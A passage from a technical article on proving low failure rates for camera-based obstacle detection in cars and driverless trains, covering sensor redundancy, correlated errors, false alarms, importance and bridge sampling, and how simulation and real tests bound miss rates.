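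Berk and colleagues met the same difficulty with three identical car sensors whose system fails when at least two of them err at once. They calculated how long each sensor must run without an error to support a system limit of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour:

| Correlation between sensors | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5,900 |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

They conclude that the problem becomes showing that the sensors' errors have a low correlation, which will probably take more testing than the sensors do. The 40-hour figure also depends on each error lasting a single measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. If errors lasted one second, independent errors would overlap about 40 times as often.

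### The cost in false alarms

Stopping when either detector fires nearly doubles the false alarms. The table assumes that each detector has a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 1%, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two detectors' misses and between their false alarms.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stop if either fires | 0.0011% | 2% |
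| Stop only if both fire | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Part of the gain from the either-fires rule may come from accepting more false alarms. The comparison with a single detector is fair only if that detector's threshold is lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the pair.

False alarms become more likely as the number of cells that can trigger one increases. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, consider a road area of 15 grid cells and an obstacle that covers six of them. A classifier recognises 85% of occupied cells but also reports 20% of empty ones as occupied. If one reported cell is enough, the system reports an obstacle on an empty road 96.5% of the time. Requiring six cells reduces this to 6.1%, but the system detects only 83.4% of obstacles. Requiring four gives 35.2% false alarms and 99.2% detection. These figures assume that errors in different cells are independent, although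 Fränzle and Hein expect those in neighbouring cells to be linked.

*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) shows the trade-off in a small prototype. An infrared motion sensor caught every intrusion but produced 39 false triggers in 40 events. Requiring an ultrasonic sensor to confirm each alarm removed all the false triggers, but the system then detected only 34 of 40 intrusions. Combining the two sensors' confidence into one score raised detection to 95%, still without false triggers. Forty events are too few to estimate either the miss rate or the false-trigger rate precisely.

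### A driverless freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use redundancy to argue that cameras alone could protect a driverless freight train at up to 120 km/h. They adopt a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

Each detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three modules with different software and training, and brakes unless all three report a clear track. It therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

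The calculation has three main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable hazard rate | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Safety integrity level 3 for railways |
| Miss rate of each channel | 0.04 | Assumed; published results suggest that at least 0.02 is realistic |
| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 per day | Assumed |

A Markov model then represents each channel capturing an image, classifying it and passing the result to a voter. The model includes faults in the sensors, the communication links and the voter. For one module it gives a miss rate of 0.0016, which equals 0.04². According to the paper, hardware faults hardly matter, so the model adds little beyond this multiplication.

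With two obstacles a day, one module alone would have a hazard rate of 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs.) For three modules the result is

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit.

Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so each adds to the number of false alarms. The paper does not calculate how often these would occur, but if each channel raised one every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

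### Looking for unseen kinds of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for obstacles that a network systematically overlooks. The test builds on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random purchases it takes to complete a set of coupons. For 50 equally common coupons, it takes 225 purchases on average.

In the test, the coupons are classes of obstacle images. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way. Testers draw random images from a large database of obstacles until every known class has appeared. They then suppose that there is one more class, which the network does not recognise, and calculate how many images they would need to draw to find it with high probability. If it does not appear in that many images, they conclude that the list is complete.

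The paper presents this as an alternative to plain random testing, which it describes as too slow for small error rates. However, a class that makes up a share u of obstacles is absent from n random images with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. By the rule of three, ruling out a class with a share of 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 independent images. The database must also contain such obstacles in realistic proportions.

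The calculation needs only a 4% miss rate per channel, which a plain test could support with 74 independent obstacles and no misses. It is harder to justify multiplying the channels' miss rates.

### Can the independence test support the final figure?

To check independence, Gleirscher and colleagues propose comparing how the two channels of a module reach their decisions. A separate algorithm marks the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A χ² test then checks for a statistical link between the two sets of marked pixels across many images. If there is a link, the developers retrain the network or change its structure; otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' misses are independent.

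This inference is weak. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a link between their pixels can be a sign that they work. Channels that rely on different pixels can still both fail when a grey object lies on grey ballast. The test also compares only two channels, but the final figure requires all six to be independent.

Even a χ² test on the misses themselves would need a very large sample. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six channels, and the average miss rate of each channel is still 4%. The hazard rate is then at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 83 times the limit, but the correlation between the misses of any two channels is only 0.0024. Among 10,000 obstacles, two independent channels would both miss about 16, and the invisible obstacle raises the expected number to about 17. Detecting such a small correlation with 80% probability takes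 about 1.4 million obstacles, while testing the complete system directly would take 2.5 million without a miss.

A simple cap on correlation would not be enough either, because the hazard rate also depends on how the failures coincide. In the beta-binomial model, used earlier for linked images of one sign, the hazard rate stays below the limit up to a correlation of about 0.03. If one obstacle in every 10,000 is invisible, the hazard rate exceeds the limit at a correlation less than a tenth as large.

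Bad weather is another common cause. According to the paper, at least one channel should detect fog or snow and raise a fault, which would stop the train. That may be reasonable for dense fog, but thin fog can hide a distant obstacle without making the image look faulty.

The paper is therefore useful as a design study, but it does not show that the train would meet its limit. It also notes that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults, and relies on UL 4600 instead. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a December 2023 report by the same group, returns to the error rates of individual networks. Better estimates of those rates would give the 4% figure more support, but independence would still need separate evidence.

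Testers can at least look for signs that the channels do not fail independently by recording how many channels miss each obstacle. If the channels were independent, all six would miss the same obstacle only four times in a billion, so a single such case would refute the assumption. Adding radar or lidar, as the paper suggests, is likely to help more than adding a seventh camera channel, because low contrast does not affect radar or lidar in the same way.

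### Importance sampling

Simulation avoids the wait for rare events, but plain random simulation can still be slow. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 1%, it takes 10¹⁰ runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for the difference. If p(x) is the real probability of conditions x and q(x) their probability in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

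(1/N) Σᵢ 1[run i fails] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose low sun on a wet road affects one encounter in 10,000, and a detector misses 20% of hazards in those conditions and none in others. Its true miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would have an 82% chance of showing no misses.

If half of the 10,000 runs take place in low sun, about 1,000 of them end in a miss. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Plain simulation would need about 56 million runs for the same precision.

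The saving in runs depends on knowing where the failures occur. The other 5,000 runs, in ordinary conditions, had no misses, but this shows only that the miss rate there is below 0.06% with 95% confidence, and that limit is 30 times the estimate. A bound that makes no assumption about where failures occur therefore needs about as many ordinary runs as a direct test, and the small standard error does not reflect this.

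DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that Dietrich and colleagues published in 2026. The tester uses a statistical model to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then draws a share α of the runs from the region identified by the model. The rest come from normal operation, so no run can have a weight above 1/(1 − α). This limit stops a few heavily weighted runs from dominating the result and lets the tester calculate an upper confidence bound. In simulations of a car following another car and a drone holding its height, the bounds were tighter than with plain sampling. DNV stresses that the bounds hold only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough.

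### Neural bridge sampling

Engineers often do not know in advance which conditions cause failures. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) approaches failures in stages. A one-in-a-million event is hard to observe, but its probability can be the product of six one-in-ten chances, each the chance of reaching the next stage. For example, a car might come within 5 m of an obstacle, then within 3 m, and so on until it collides.

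The method needs a safety score f for each run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and a level L at or below which the run counts as a failure. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a sample of conditions from normal operation.
2. Give conditions whose score is above L less weight the further above it they are, so that the sample shifts towards failure.
3. Move the sampled conditions around, using the slope of f to find more dangerous ones.
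4. Estimate the ratio between the old and new stages from their overlap. A neural network reshapes the two distributions so that they overlap more.
5. Repeat until enough runs fail, then multiply the ratios.

For a given relative error, the number of simulations the new method needs grows roughly with the square of log p, where p is the failure probability, while the number plain simulation needs grows with 1/p. The table compares the typical relative errors of the two methods when both use the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the task. The last column shows how many times more simulations plain simulation would need to match the new method's error.

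| Task | Failure probability | Plain error | Bridge error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 7% | 230 times |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 10% | 110 times |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 9% | 11 times |
| Racing program 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 48% | 5 times |
| Racing program 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 35% | 8 times |
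| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 31% | 2.6 times |

The savings are large when the failures are easy to approach gradually. In the hill-climbing task, the dangerous conditions form a very irregular region, and an older staged method did worse there than plain simulation. The controller in that task was formally proven to succeed when the car starts at rest, but small random starting speeds caused the failures.

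The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other. Plain simulation with the same budget could not distinguish their rates of severe failure.

The method's error formula is exact only for very large samples that cover the conditions thoroughly, so the method gives an estimate, not a bound with a stated confidence. Sinha and colleagues also assume that the distribution of real operating conditions is known, and warn that a difference between simulated and real conditions could cause overconfidence.

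### Simulating the errors instead of the images

Cameras make simulation harder because a network may fail on real photographs but not on computer-generated ones, or the other way round. A perception-error model avoids generating images. It predicts how likely the real detector is to find a vehicle from a description of the scene, such as the vehicle's distance and type. The simulator then draws detections and misses at random with these probabilities.

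In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained such a model on a YOLOv3 detector's results for 37,498 labelled objects in real traffic images. The model's 14 inputs describe the object's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. The simulated car then followed 15 m behind another car at 70 km/h until the car in front braked sharply.

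A crash required a long series of misses, so the sampler learned, over ten rounds of 100 simulations, to make misses more likely at the distances where they could contribute to a crash. It then estimated the crash probability from 100 further runs.

| Method | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Every detection has a 50% chance | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
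| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50% method produced the most crashes but the worst estimate, because its crashes involved extremely unlikely sequences of misses. Its estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude lower than the learned sampler's, yet looked precise because its standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate. The learned sampler's standard error was three quarters of its estimate, and plain simulation could not provide a true value for comparison.

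The assumption behind the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is much more doubtful. The model has no input for whether the detector missed the previous image, so misses in the model are independent once the 14 inputs are fixed. If one car in 10,000 were undetectable throughout an encounter, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁴, or 20 billion times higher. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the inputs probably leave out important influences such as weather, time of day and reflections. These conditions tend to persist from image to image.

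Developers can check this assumption on real video by comparing how often the detector misses the same car in 5, 10 or 20 successive images with how often the model predicts it will. If the detector produces long runs of misses to which the model assigns almost no probability, the model needs a memory or further inputs before anyone relies on its crash probabilities.

### Carrying image-level bounds into a system model

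A perception-error model also inherits sampling error from its training data. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each estimated detection probability with a range:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection probability in each. With s bins and an overall δ, each interval has confidence 1 − δ/s.
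2. Fit a logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval, at both ends, by the amount the curve changes within the bin.
3. Combine these ranges with a model of the car's movement and braking. A model checker, which works through all the model's possible sequences of states, calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a crash.

The widening is necessary because the detection rate at a given distance can differ from the average for its bin. Suppose 1,000 images between 30 m and 40 m give an average detection rate of 50%. The confidence interval, before the correction for several bins, is about 47% to 53%. If the fitted curve falls 24 points across the bin, from 62% to 38%, the final range is 23% to 77%. A bin 2 m wide would contain about 200 images and have a wider confidence interval, 43% to 57%, but the curve would change by only 5 points. The final range would be 38%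 to 62%.

With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of avoiding a crash lies between the two calculated values if the widening covers the real change within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a YOLO11 network and a stationary car as the obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Their range contained the measured crash rate at every bin width tested. A model without confidence intervals never contained that rate, and a model without the widening contained it only for narrow bins.

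These results support both corrections, but at a crash rate of 66%, far above the rates that safety cases need. The method also treats images as independent in two places. The 181,000 images for the perception model came from only 500 approaches, with about nine images per approach in each 5 m bin. If the perception system usually succeeded or failed on all nine together, the confidence intervals would be up to three times too narrow.

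In the system model, as in that of Innes and Ramamoorthy, the chance of a miss does not depend on earlier misses, so the model can badly understate the danger from cars that are undetectable throughout an approach. Adding a hidden state for such cars would fix this, but testers would then have to bound how common these cars are, which requires many different cars rather than many images.

### How real tests can bound the simulation gap

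Testers can measure the gap by recreating real encounters in the simulator. Whenever the real system misses a hazard, the simulated one either misses it too or wrongly detects it. Therefore

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + P(real miss and simulated hit),

as long as the recreated encounters are a random sample from the operating domain.

If 3,000 encounters contain no real miss that the simulator failed to reproduce, the last term is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. A simulated miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would then give a bound of about 10⁻³ on the real rate. But if the real system missed nothing in those 3,000 encounters, they would give the same bound without a simulator. A tighter bound requires an assumption, for example that the simulator is as accurate in rare conditions as in common ones.

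Real tests are more useful in the conditions that the simulator identifies as dangerous. In the earlier example, the simulator predicted a miss rate of 20% in low sun on a wet road. Suppose testers stage 100 real encounters in those conditions and the detector misses 30 hazards. The exact upper bound on the miss rate in those conditions is 38%, so if they make up at most one encounter in 10,000, they add at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall miss rate. This part of the bound does not depend on how realistic the simulator's images are, because the simulator was used only to choose which conditions to test.

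The remaining conditions still need real evidence. If 15,000 encounters in those conditions contain no misses, the conditions add at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the miss rate, for a total of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ with at least 90% confidence. An engineer who believes that the simulator has found every dangerous condition could instead quote 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. A safety case should give both figures and state that the lower one depends on this belief.
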